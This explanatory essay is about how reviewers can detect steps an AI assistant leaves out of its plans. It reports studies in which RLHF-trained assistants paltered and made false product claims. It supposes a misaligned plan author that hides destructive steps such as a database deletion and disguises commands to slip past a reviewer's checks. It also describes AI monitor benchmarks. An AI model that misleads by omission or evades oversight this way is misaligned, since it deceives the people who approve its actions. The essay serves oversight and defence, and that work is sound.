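*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that training can make AI systems more likely to mislead people with true statements, a practice called *paltering*. For example, an assistant might praise an investment fund's past returns and leave out its high risk. A plan that lists four harmless steps and omits a fifth, harmful one could also be paltering.

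Their main experiment used a simulated shop in which the customer could see only prices and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. After the training, user ratings went up and paltering rose by 57.8%. It rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two other sets of questions.

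Paltering, or misleading with selective truths, also did more damage after training. The researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of customers' choices, holding the other kinds constant. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, overtaking the loss from unsupported claims, which stayed at a little over 0.5.

The study's most striking figures measure false statements, not omissions. When the assistant didn't know whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed the product had it 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it knew the product lacked the feature, the figures were 11.8% and 67.9%.

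To find out whether the models had become confused or had stopped caring, Liang and colleagues compared what a model asserted with the probability it gave to the same statement in a multiple-choice question. Their index is:

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between that probability and whether the model asserts the statement. The index is close to 0 both for an honest model, which asserts statements it assigns a high probability (*r* close to 1), and for a consistent liar, which asserts statements it assigns a low probability (*r* close to −1). It approaches 1 only when assertions have little to do with the model's estimates. Training raised the index by 0.285, which suggests that training changed what the models reported more than their ability to track the truth.

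In larger models, all four main kinds of misleading language also increased when prompts told an assistant to serve both a user and an institution whose interests conflicted. Asking these models to reason in writing before they answered also increased paltering, by 11.5% in GPT-4o-mini. So a reviewer shouldn't assume that an assistant that thinks longer about a plan will be more candid in it.

It is unclear how much of this applies to plans in 2026. The models were old or small by current standards, and they were advising customers, not asking for permission to act. Another language model did the labelling, and judgements of paltering are partly subjective. Human raters agreed only slightly more often than chance, although the labelling model matched the majority of them 70% to 90% of the time. The study gives good reason to test AI plan authors for misleading omissions, but we can't use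 it to set *q* for any of them.

### Telling carelessness from concealment

An omission can mislead a reviewer without the author meaning it to. *Paltering* implies an intention to mislead, which is hard to infer from a text. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, uses labelling rules meant to separate intentional from unintentional misleading. A model does not count as deceptive for making an ordinary mistake, shortening an answer, leaving out irrelevant details or openly declining to disclose something. A contradiction is not enough evidence by itself. Even a model that recommends something harmful does not count as deceptive if it doesn't try to hide or misrepresent it.

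Under these rules, an assistant has deceived the reviewer if it left out the deletion because the reviewer would say no, but not if it left it out because it considered the deletion cleanup. The plan is the same in either case, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as a record of the assistant's reasoning or its behaviour on other occasions.

Such evidence could come from giving an assistant the same migration many times and changing only what it knows about the reviewer. In half of the runs, the assistant reads in its instructions that she is happy for old databases to be deleted, and in the other half that she usually refuses. A careless author should forget the deletion about equally often in both. If the assistant omits the deletion in 5 runs out of 100 with the relaxed reviewer and in 40 out of 100 with the strict one, carelessness can't explain the difference. An equal result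 would be weaker evidence than an unequal one, because an assistant that recognises the test could behave well throughout.

Liang and colleagues' results suggest an intermediate case. If training rewards an assistant whenever a reviewer approves its plan, the assistant may learn to leave unwelcome steps out of its plans, just as the shop assistants learned to give pleasing answers. It could do this without intending to deceive her, but it would omit exactly the steps she would have refused. When deciding whether to approve a plan, she should therefore treat the assistant like an author that conceals steps.

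If the reader suspects that the author left out the deletion through carelessness, it is quick and sensible to ask, "What will happen to the old database?" A careless author will usually admit to the deletion. But an author who is concealing it may lie, so if she suspects concealment, she needs evidence that the author doesn't control.

### Approving a plan from an author that may be misaligned

An AI system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that the people responsible for it don't share. There is a serious case for taking no reassurance from what such an author leaves out of a plan. The cooperative inference, that a missing step won't happen, is only as reliable as the author's habit of listing harmful steps, and a misaligned author can choose to omit the step the reviewer would most want to see. It can behave well for a hundred plans and leave a deletion out of the next, so its average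 record on past plans is weak evidence about that one.

But if the reviewer applied this policy to every possible unlisted step, she could never approve anything. The assistant might email the customers, change the passwords, or rent a thousand more servers. A plan can't list everything the assistant won't do, and adding "I will do nothing else" doesn't help, because an author willing to hide a step would be willing to write that too. Human reviewers have this problem less only because they generally give human colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

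The best reply is that she doesn't need to be equally suspicious of everything. Suppose she puts the chance of an unlisted step at 1.4%, as in the mixed example above. If the step would delete a database that takes 300 hours to rebuild, the expected loss is about four hours, and an hour of checking is worthwhile if it removes most of the risk. If the step would delete a log file that takes two hours to replace, the expected loss is under two minutes, and she should skip the check. She can keep making the cooperative inference except about the few steps that could do serious harm.

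For those few, she can use checks that work whether or not the author is honest. Even an imperfect check can lower the risk a lot. Suppose an author never lists deletions, so a plan that mentions none still leaves a 10% risk of one, and a search of the author's migration script would find 80% of them. If the search finds nothing, the risk falls to about 2%. A read-only account could lower it further. Sperber and colleagues similarly distinguish accepting a claim because of who made it from accepting it because you can see that it is sound. Checking the account's permissions lets her do the second, whereas relying on the plan means trusting its author.

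This answers the objection about finite plans but leaves two weaknesses. A misaligned author may work out what the reviewer checks and do harm that her checks miss, for example by disguising a command so that her search doesn't find it. The reviewer may also leave something off her list of serious harms, and then she will be trusting the author about it without having decided to. She should at least not let the author write the list. Limited suspicion with independent checks still seems better than trusting every omission or approving nothing, but the argument for it rests on invented numbers and on experiments with exams, cards and toys. None of the studies described here tested it on reviewers of AI plans.

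## Search for steps that are missing

The reviewer can doubt what the plan implies about the old database because she has thought about that database. But it never occurred to her that the sample rows might leave the company, so she has drawn no conclusion about them that she could doubt. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' disclosure game were too trusting, but they knew what the sender could have told them. The reviewer first needs something to bring the missing step to mind.

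### A car that will not start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used one for a car that fails to start and tested how changes to the diagram affected people's judgement of it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later chapter by the same researchers, gives the main figures.

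One group of 93 students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two other groups, of 29 and 26 students, saw trees with three of the named branches removed. All the students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

| Branch | Full tree | Starting, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
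|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| *What "all other" should have been* | *7.8* | *46.8* | *61.1* |

The last row is the first group's figure for "all other" plus the share that group gave to the removed branches. In the middle column, the first group had attributed 39 delays in 100 to the removed branches, but "all other" rose by only about six. The students gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see, so the share of delays they attributed to the battery rose from about a quarter to more than two-fifths.

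They did this even though, according to the instructions, the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it was less common for cars to fail to start.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen saw the full tree, and sixteen saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. "All other" was 6.0 for the first group and 21.5 for the second, when it should have reached 44.1. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "all other", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. The groups were small, but experience may have helped somewhat.

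The participants were estimating how common some familiar faults are, not approving anything, and nobody had a motive for hiding the ignition system from them. So the experiment doesn't show how often a reviewer will overlook a deletion. It does suggest that she may focus her worry on the steps in front of her, such as whether the row counts will match, and that reminding her that there may be other steps won't correct this.

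### Why people overlook what is missing

Psychologists have offered several explanations for the result, and *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three of them. The first is availability. People judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and a branch on the page comes to mind more easily than one that isn't there. The second is ambiguity. A fault can often go under more than one heading, so a reader who thinks of a faulty ignition may count it under "battery". The third is credibility. Readers assume that whoever drew the tree knew about cars and would have included the main causes. To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and observed which causes people came up with.

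The explanations imply different remedies. The credibility explanation resembles the exhaustive reading, since the reader infers something from what the author left out. If credibility were the only cause, a reviewer could protect herself by trusting the author less. Under the availability explanation, distrust helps little, because even a suspicious reader has to think of the ignition system before she can wonder about it.

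The original results fit availability fairly well. Ambiguity alone wouldn't explain why people who saw the shortened tree thought starting failures were less common, because moving a fault from one heading to another doesn't change the total. The warning that the list was incomplete should have weakened any belief that it covered everything, but readers could still have assumed that it covered the *main* causes, so credibility may well have played some part.

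Experiments by Brems, which Martin (1989) describes in *Risk perception and precautionary intent for common consumer products*, also support availability. Brems asked people to list the kinds of accident that happen with various household products. Participants believed they had listed 80% of the possibilities, but they had listed 40%. When they then saw a list compiled from earlier participants' answers, they said more often that they had failed to recall an accident than that they hadn't known about it. A reviewer may likewise know that test data sometimes goes to outside services, and still not think of it while reading "Run the tests".

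Consumer researchers, including David Sanbonmatsu and Frank Kardes, call this insensitivity to missing information *omission neglect*. For example, a shopper might judge a camera by the features its advertisement mentions without allowing for those it leaves out.

### Half the facts can feel like enough

Reviewers may not feel uneasy when something important is missing. People felt no such unease in an experiment by Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), *The illusion of information adequacy*. In the experiment, 1,261 people read about a school whose water supply was drying up and said whether it should merge with another school or stay separate. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for only one side.

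People who had read about half the facts rated their information just as adequate as the control group did (an estimated difference of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1) and felt just as competent to decide. But their decisions depended heavily on which half they had read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against it.

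The half-informed groups were also slightly more confident in their recommendations, averaging 0.71 against 0.65. When the researchers asked people how much they still had questions about the school, every group averaged around the middle of the scale, whether or not it had read everything. A reviewer who approves a plan because she has no questions left may likewise be relying on a poor signal of whether anything is missing.

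Some of the half-informed participants then read a second article with the missing arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that these readers would keep their first recommendation, but about a third changed it, and overall support for merging ended up close to the control group's. If reviewers behave similarly, asking about the old database is still worthwhile even after they have formed a good opinion of the plan.

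The participants had no reason to suspect that the article was one-sided, and their answers had no consequences. People whose job is to find problems may do better, though the mechanics' results suggest that they could still miss a lot.

### People reviewing an AI's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the study closest to the reviewer's situation. In a simulation, 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers examined how people's involvement in each stage affected their trust and the results.

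People could repair some imperfect plans and errors in execution, and the agent then performed better. But being involved didn't teach them when to trust the outcome. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. In some tasks, people made the plan worse. Taking part also demanded a lot of mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions.

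Missing steps are especially hard to notice in a plausible plan, because an omission leaves no visible flaw. But a plan can also be wrong because it includes a bad step or puts the steps in a bad order, and trust ratings don't separate these errors from omissions. To measure how often reviewers notice a missing step, researchers would have to remove known steps from plans and count how many of those omissions the reviewers find.

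### AI monitors that look for gaps

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, have done something similar with AI models and software documents. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests *monitors*, which are AI models that look over an agent's work and point out decisions that a person should check. One part of it, SpecGAP, contains 100 tasks built as follows:

1. The researchers take a software project and a document that describes in detail what the software should do.
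2. They delete several important requirements from the document, usually four or five. One could be the rule for scoring unanswered questions in a test of AI models, which can change which model ranks first.
3. They check that the remaining text is coherent and doesn't give away what they deleted.
4. They leave the code alone and record where it implements each deleted requirement.

This produced 484 gaps. Two people checked the records independently and agreed on 92.4% of them. The monitor gets the shortened document and the code, and must report each behaviour that is in the code but not in the document, along with a question about it for the user.

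The main measure, Semantic F1 or SF1, rewards a monitor for finding the gaps and penalises it for reporting other things. Two other AI models act as judges. They match the monitor's findings to the deleted requirements, giving 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. If *w* is the total of these scores, *P* is *w* divided by the number of findings, *R* is *w* divided by the number of deleted requirements, and:

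SF1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose a document has five gaps and a monitor reports ten findings, of which two match fully and one partly. Then *w* is 2.5, *P* is 0.25, *R* is 0.5 and SF1 is about 0.33.

A second measure, Question Quality, scores the monitor's questions about the gaps it found. A third checks whether it pointed to the right code.

The researchers also tested their own method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. It groups pieces of code by what they do together, links related groups, and shows them to the monitor beside the matching passages of the document.

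| Monitor | SF1, original material | SF1, with the graph | Question Quality, original material |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 | 0.218 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 | 0.326 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 | 0.392 | 0.689 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.785 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.832 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 | 0.505 | 0.923 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.887 |
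| Kimi K3 | 0.494 | 0.558 | 0.927 |

The graph raised SF1 for seven of the eight models, though the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 was tiny. The right-hand column is perhaps more useful to a reviewer. The best monitors produced very good questions about the gaps they found, so their main difficulty was finding gaps.

The scores may understate what monitors can do. If a monitor reports a real gap that the researchers didn't create, the finding matches none of theirs and lowers *P*. The researchers also ran every model with its reasoning turned off or set low. But the monitors could see the missing behaviour in the code, an advantage that someone reading only a plan lacks. SpecGAP tests AI models that read code, so it is weak evidence of how well people find gaps in plans. It is more relevant to a reviewer who gives a monitor both the plan and the migration script.

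Another part of the benchmark, FeedbackTrace, uses 100 real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor receives the session up to the objection and must identify the decision that led to it. Working from the original record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest.

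They also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a set of reviews. One review checks whether the plan or the user's request leaves open a choice that could greatly affect the work. In one case, a plan listed both accuracy and recall as measures without ranking them. Codex asked which mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. Codex raised the important issue in all five cases they describe when it had the reviews, and in none without them. This is a good demonstration, but we can't estimate from five selected cases how often such a review would miss something or raise a false alarm.

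### A search by type of consequence

The fault-tree results suggest that "Will anything else happen?" is a weak question. The students had a line for "all other problems" and still attributed far too few delays to it. When the tree listed starting, ignition and mischief, students attributed 39 of every 100 delays to them. A reviewer should therefore name the kinds of things that could go wrong and ask about each.

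She should start her search before she reads the plan, by writing down what this sort of work could do to the things she is responsible for. Once she has read four sensible steps, they may crowd out everything else. She can then go through six types of consequence:

| Type of consequence | Question for the author | What it could bring up in the database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | What will no longer exist afterwards? | The old database |
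| Data leaving the system | What data will reach anyone outside the company, including during tests? | The sample rows |
| Credentials | Which passwords, keys and permissions will this use or change? | Old accounts that still work after the move |
| Spending | What will cost money, and when will the cost stop? | Two servers running at once, with no date for switching one off |
| Lasting changes | What could we not undo a week later, and how would we undo the rest? | The missing backup |
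| Effects on other people | Who else relies on anything that will change? | A finance team whose reports read from the old server |

The rows about the old accounts, the second server's cost and the finance team raise possibilities that weren't in the original example. The other three rows are about the two harmful steps that the assistant left out and the backup it wasn't going to make.

Most of the questions are about what will happen rather than what the assistant will do, so they also cover the side effects of listed steps. For a short plan, the reviewer can also ask the questions about the greatest risks for each step, such as "What data leaves when you copy the tables?" and "What data leaves when you run the tests?"

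Asking lets her infer more from an omission. If the assistant answers the second question with "the usage report that the migration tool sends", she has reason to conclude that no sample rows will leave, provided the assistant has checked and isn't hiding anything. An author can make asking unnecessary by answering all six questions in the plan, even when the answer is "none".

This procedure is inferred from experiments on cars, schools and household products, and has not been tested on plans. Researchers could test it using the method behind SpecGAP. They would take plans for finished migrations, remove steps that they know took place, and give the plans to reviewers with and without the six questions. They would also need to include some intact plans, to measure how often the questions lead reviewers to pursue problems that don't exist.

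### What the checklist can miss

The six questions are also a short list, so a reviewer who relies on them may overlook problems they don't cover. Suppose the company's alerts still monitor the old server after the move. Nobody will be warned if the new server fails, but the reviewer could answer all six questions correctly without noticing, because nothing has been deleted, sent out or spent, and anyone can change the setting later.

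A checklist can also miss a single event that defeats several safeguards at once. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the electrical cables weren't kept apart. An inspector who checked each system separately could have passed all five. In the database example, the assistant might truthfully say it will keep the old database and make a backup, but store both on the old server. If someone wipes that server, the company loses both copies. To catch this, the reviewer has to ask what her safeguards have in common.

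Working through a list can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In another of Brems's experiments, people drew their own fault trees for product accidents and then estimated how often people were injured. They trusted these estimates more than their earlier quick guesses, but the estimates were no better. Martin found much the same in her study, where people who wrote or received accident scenarios estimated no better than others and sometimes did worse. People in both studies were estimating frequencies, whereas a reviewer only needs to think of the right step once. Still, six completed answers don't prove that she has found everything.

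For an important plan, a second reviewer can help if the two reviewers write their lists separately. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many steps both have missed. Suppose that one lists eight possible unlisted steps, the other lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's steps. If she also found half of all the unlisted steps, there are twelve in total. Together the reviewers have found ten, so they have missed about two. The true number is probably higher, because both will tend to think of the same obvious steps.

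Reviewers can also add a question whenever a migration goes wrong in a way the list didn't cover. But a list built only from past accidents can miss kinds that haven't happened yet. The geographer Robert Kates saw that people who managed land on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as the limit of what they needed to worry about. Similarly, a company that has lost a database but never leaked customer data may have five questions about deletion and none about where its data goes.

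## How courts decide whether a list excludes what it omits

After noticing that the plan doesn't mention the old database, the reviewer still has to decide what the omission means. Judges face a similar problem when a dispute involves something missing from a statute's list. They have to decide whether the legislature meant to exclude it or just didn't mention it.

The argument for exclusion is called *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, Latin for "the expression of one thing is the exclusion of another". It is one of the *canons of construction*, the presumptions judges use to work out what a statute means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), for example, if Congress has named certain grounds for liability, a court may conclude that there are no others. The canon works much like an exhaustive reading, and a statute's wording and context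 can rebut it.

### When the inference fails

*Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002) arose after Chevron turned away a worker because it believed the job would endanger his health. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from using standards that screen out disabled people unless those standards relate to the job and are necessary for the business. It adds that these standards "may include" a requirement that a worker not pose a direct threat to other people in the workplace. A federal regulation also let employers reject people whose disabilities endangered only themselves. The courts had to decide whether Congress had ruled this out by naming only threats to others.

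The appeals court thought it obviously had, as *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?* (Chen, 2025) recounts. The judges noted that the committee reports, hearings and floor debate on the Act never applied the term "direct threat" to the disabled person's own safety. They also saw a policy of letting disabled people decide which risks to run. But the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation, according to the online court archive Oyez.

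Chen describes three reasons for the decision. First, the words "may include" suggested that threats to others were only an example, and the broad tests of job relevance and business necessity allowed the agency to add others. Second, lawyers and agencies had no settled habit of mentioning threats to others and threats to the worker together, so leaving one out was not "like ignoring a twin". Third, if naming threats to people in the workplace ruled out threats to the worker, as the worker argued, it would also rule out threats to people outside the workplace, and an employer might have to hire someone who endangered the neighbours.

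The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Co.* (2003) concerned a missed deadline. In 1992 Congress ordered the Commissioner of Social Security to assign each eligible retired coal miner to a company that would pay for the miner's benefits. The assignments were due before October 1, 1993, but the Commissioner could not finish in time, according to the Justice Department's brief, *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal Company*. The statute didn't mention late assignments, and the Court had to decide whether they were void.

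Writing for the Court, Justice Souter (2003) held that the late assignments were valid. The deadline was meant to make the Commissioner act promptly, and the power to assign miners did not end when the deadline passed. Congress may never have considered what should happen if the Commissioner missed it.

The third case concerned a 1998 law that lets three groups of people temporarily fill a vacant federal office. Subsection (a)(1) covers one of these groups, "first assistants". Another subsection, which begins "notwithstanding subsection (a)(1)", restricts people from filling an office temporarily while they are nominated to fill it permanently. Lafe Solomon became acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board in June 2010, and President Obama nominated him for the permanent post the following January. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules President's Power to Make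 Temporary Appointments is Limited* reports that an ambulance company challenged his service between the nomination and November 2013.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. SW General, Inc* (2017) limits the canon to cases in which the circumstances make it reasonable to conclude that Congress left the term out on purpose. The Board argued that the restriction applied only to first assistants, and so not to Solomon, a senior employee, because its opening "notwithstanding" clause mentions only subsection (a)(1). The Court rejected this by six votes to two. A "notwithstanding" clause shows only which provision wins if two conflict, so it doesn't suggest that Congress meant to exclude what the clause leaves out. The restriction itself covered any "person" serving under "this section", and *Appointments*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, notes that Congress could easily have chosen narrower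 words to reach only first assistants.

### When it succeeds

The court did accept the inference in *Fox v. Grayson* (2010), a Kentucky case that Chen discusses alongside *Echazabal*. Kentucky's constitution lets the legislature decide how to fill minor state offices, by a method that "may include a requirement of consent by the Senate". A statute required both the Senate and the House to confirm the governor's appointments to a council. The Kentucky Supreme Court concluded that the constitution excluded the House by naming the Senate.

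The wording alone doesn't explain why the two cases came out differently, since the words "may include" had counted against the inference in *Echazabal*. The Kentucky court pointed out that the power to confirm appointments could be assigned in only a few ways, to the Senate, the House, or both. Choosing one ruled out the others. In *Echazabal*, by contrast, an employer could easily have one standard about threats to others and another about threats to the worker.

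Chen thinks the court's argument gets much of its force from history. Kentucky had never given its House the power to confirm appointments. The phrase about the Senate entered the constitution in 1992, during a dispute over whether the Senate could have that power, and the ballot question mentioned only the Senate. A reader who didn't know this history could reasonably have taken the Senate as an example.

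### Objections to the canon

In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point". If he was right, a judge can decide a case on other grounds and then cite whichever canon fits. Chen uses two canons about phrases at the end of a list to illustrate the problem. If a teacher forbids students to "complete or check" their homework using online help, the phrase "using online help" applies to both verbs, since no teacher forbids students to complete homework. But if the teacher forbids them to "ignore or check" it using online help, the phrase applies only to "check". The two rules have the same grammar, so readers use what they know about teachers to decide which verbs the phrase applies to.

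Chen replies that opposing canons contradict each other only if each one dictates a conclusion. He compares them to two neighbouring verses in Proverbs. One advises against answering a fool according to his folly, in case you become like him, and the next advises doing so, in case he thinks himself wise. A person who knows both has a better idea of what to consider before replying. Similarly, *expressio unius* can draw a judge's attention to a possible reading, but the evidence for that reading has to come from elsewhere.

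This answers the charge of contradiction, but a canon that only suggests possibilities can't settle a close case, which is what many judges want canons for. Still, opposing canons may cause less confusion in practice than Llewellyn feared. Chen cites work by Eric Martínez in which lawyers and laypeople tended to agree on what a legal text meant even when canons supported both sides.

Critics also object that an omission can't be a decision if the drafters never thought about the omitted case. The test in *SW General* partly addresses this objection, because it requires a court to find some sign that the omission was deliberate. But unless someone asks drafters, a court can only guess at what they usually have in mind.

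*Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) reports interviews with 137 congressional staff responsible for drafting laws, conducted over five months in 2011 and 2012. The staff came from both parties, both chambers, 26 committees and Congress's professional drafting offices, and each answered 171 questions. Gluck and Bressman classify *expressio unius* as an "approximation canon", a rule that drafters don't know as a legal doctrine but whose assumptions match the way they draft.

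This supports the canon fairly well, since it suggests that drafters often leave things out of lists on purpose, but it doesn't show that they considered the particular omission in any one case. Another of the survey's findings counts against the canon. Courts presume that every word in a statute adds meaning, but the staff said that they knowingly include redundant words to satisfy political interests. An item may therefore be on a list because a lobby asked for it, in which case its presence doesn't show that the drafters considered all the similar items and chose this one.

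The philosopher Andrei Marmor raises a different doubt, about whether lawmakers are cooperative speakers. As Chen reports his view, legislation is often strategic speech, so the commitments that hearers rely on in conversation may not hold. Suppose two parties agree on a list of three banned chemicals, but one expects courts to treat the list as complete and the other expects regulators to add to it. A court cannot discover their shared intention about a fourth chemical because they have none, and they may have avoided the subject to save the deal.

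Chen answers that whether people apply conversational norms to statutes is an empirical question, and he cites a 2022 study that found some evidence that both laypeople and lawyers do. But the experiment with the rival colleague suggested that people can draw an inference from a strategic speaker without being right to trust it. A better answer is based on fairness. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2022), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside*, note that courts often justify reading statutes in their ordinary sense by saying that the public should be able to understand and rely on them. On that view, ordinary readers' understanding of a list matters even if the legislators who wrote it were bargaining.

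### What ordinary readers infer

The legal scholar Max Radin complained in 1930 that the canon contradicts how most people speak. Tobia and colleagues tested this and other canons by giving hypothetical rules to 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students. They kept the scenarios short, so that each contained the wording supposed to trigger a canon and little that might override it.

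The results partly support Radin. In one scenario, 64% of people did not draw the *expressio unius* inference, according to Chen. People followed another canon much more often. *Ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind", limits a general term at the end of a list to things like those before it. When a law mentioned "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages", 70% of people took it to cover only alcoholic drinks, and 62% did so when the same words appeared in a company's rule. Tobia and colleagues don't recommend abandoning *expressio unius*, but they suggest that courts usually describe too broadly when it applies. This fits the Supreme Court's insistence that a list alone isn't enough to justify the inference.

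Chen tested whether telling people about a canon changes how they read. He recruited about 1,500 adults chosen to resemble the US population. In the *expressio unius* scenario, some read about a law that requires animal feed labels to state "the ingredients from which the feed is made". Others read that a manufacturer had given the same instruction to a graphic designer. All then said whether the label must also give the percentage of each ingredient.

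One group got no guidance. A second was told to give the words their ordinary, everyday meaning. A third got that instruction and a plain-language explanation of the canon. The explanation gave the example of a park sign that allows pets on weekdays, which suggests that they aren't allowed at weekends, and warned that the inference doesn't always hold. The percentages below are calculated from Chen's estimates.

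| Said the label must include percentages | No guidance | Ordinary meaning | Ordinary meaning and the canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on animal feed | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Instruction to a designer | 55% | 59% | 44% |

Compared with no guidance, the canon reduced agreement by 9.1 percentage points in the legal version and 11.6 in the everyday one, both statistically significant differences. But the group that read about the canon had also been told to use the ordinary meaning, so the fairest comparison is with the middle column. On that comparison, the canon reduced agreement by 15.1 points in the everyday version (p = 0.001). In the legal version, agreement was 3.9 points higher with the canon, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.367). The 9.1-point fall in the legal version may therefore have come from the ordinary-meaning instruction rather than the canon.

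Chen's article is inconsistent about which comparison was significant in the legal version. In the results section it is the comparison with the group given no guidance, but in the summary it is the one with the ordinary-meaning group. His table of estimates matches the results section, so the summary is probably a slip. He also made sixteen such comparisons across four canons, which weakens the evidence for the 9.1-point difference (p = 0.034). The everyday result is stronger, though it comes from a single scenario.

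Even after reading about the canon, 56% of people in the legal version thought the label needed percentages, a requirement the law didn't mention. Perhaps they thought a useful feed label would give percentages, just as the reviewer thought a sensible migration would include a backup.

### Using the courts' tests on a plan

No one appears to have tested the courts' reasoning on plans, but some of it fits them well. The "twin" test in *Echazabal* is probably the most useful part. If the company's migration plans usually say "switch the application over, then delete the old database", a plan that includes only the switch omits half of a familiar pair, which looks deliberate. But the omission means very little if earlier plans rarely mention the old database even when somebody deleted it.

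Courts make similar comparisons between statutes. The Congressional Research Service describes cases in which the Supreme Court pointed to another law that clearly expressed a meaning, and concluded that Congress "knew how" to express it but had chosen not to in the statute at issue. Some lower courts also presume that Congress acts intentionally when it includes words in one section of an act and omits them from another. Similarly, if a plan says "delete the temporary tables on the new server" but lists no deletions on the old one, a reviewer could infer that none are planned there, since the author evidently thinks some deletions are worth listing. The inference is weaker when comparing plans by different authors, who may have different habits.

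The reviewer can also apply the Court's concern about excluding too much by checking what else her reasoning would rule out. If she thinks that the database will survive because the plan doesn't mention a deletion, the same reasoning would rule out the network connection, which she knows will happen. She therefore needs a reason that applies to the deletion and not to the connection, such as evidence that this author normally lists destructive steps.

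*Barnhart* suggests caution about times and dates. If the assistant writes "I will copy the tables before 6 a.m.", the reviewer may assume that it will stop at six even if it hasn't finished. But the assistant may only expect to finish by then, and may keep copying while customers are using the system. If the reviewer needs it to stop, the plan should include a line such as "If the copy is not finished by 6 a.m., stop and restore service."

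The mistake in *SW General* was to read too much into the mention of one item. Suppose a plan says, "Despite the finance team's standing access, no one may log in to the old server during the copy." The plan mentions the finance team because its access conflicts with the ban, so the mention does not imply that everyone else may log in.

Catch-all phrases need more care than the figures on alcoholic drinks might suggest. A reviewer who reads "remove temporary files, old logs and other unneeded data" would probably not expect the assistant to delete a customer database, because it is so unlike the other items. But the assistant may think "unneeded" is what the items have in common. Explaining the canon to both might not help. In Chen's experiment, people read about a tax on "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware". Those who also read an explanation of *ejusdem generis* were 12 points more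 likely to include paper napkins than those told only to use the ordinary meaning, although napkins are arguably unlike the listed items.

Explaining *expressio unius* to a reviewer could even make her less safe. In the everyday version of Chen's experiment, the explanation made people more willing to treat an unmentioned requirement as excluded. A reviewer who responded the same way would become more confident that an unlisted deletion won't happen, whether or not the author deserved that confidence. She would do better to follow Chen's advice and treat the canon as a suggestion, which gives her a reason to ask whether the omission means there won't be a deletion but doesn't settle the question.

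A court usually can't ask the people who wrote a list whether they meant to exclude what it omits. Hundreds of legislators may have voted for a statute for different reasons, and some may have died before the dispute began. The judges also have to choose a reading even if the evidence is evenly balanced. A plan's reviewer can often ask its sole author before anything has happened, and can withhold approval until the author answers. The author might still be ignorant or dishonest, but the reviewer can at least find out whether the author meant anything by the omission.

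Plans are also easier to learn from than statutes. Chen argues that nobody can establish how often a canon gives the right reading of a statute, because people disagree about how to determine the right reading. A reviewer of a plan mainly wants to know whether an unlisted step will happen, and that can be checked afterwards. A company could go through its last hundred migrations and count how often somebody deleted the old database when the plan didn't mention it. Its reviewers would learn more about its plans from that count than from any general presumption about lists.

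The reviewer is most like a judge when she can't reach the plan's author. She may inherit a half-finished migration from a colleague who has left, along with a plan from an AI session that has ended and kept no record of its reasoning. She then has to rely on the kinds of evidence courts use, such as earlier plans, the request that led to this one and the wording of its other lines. Unlike a court, she can also keep the old database running while she investigates.

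## Write a plan that says whether it is complete

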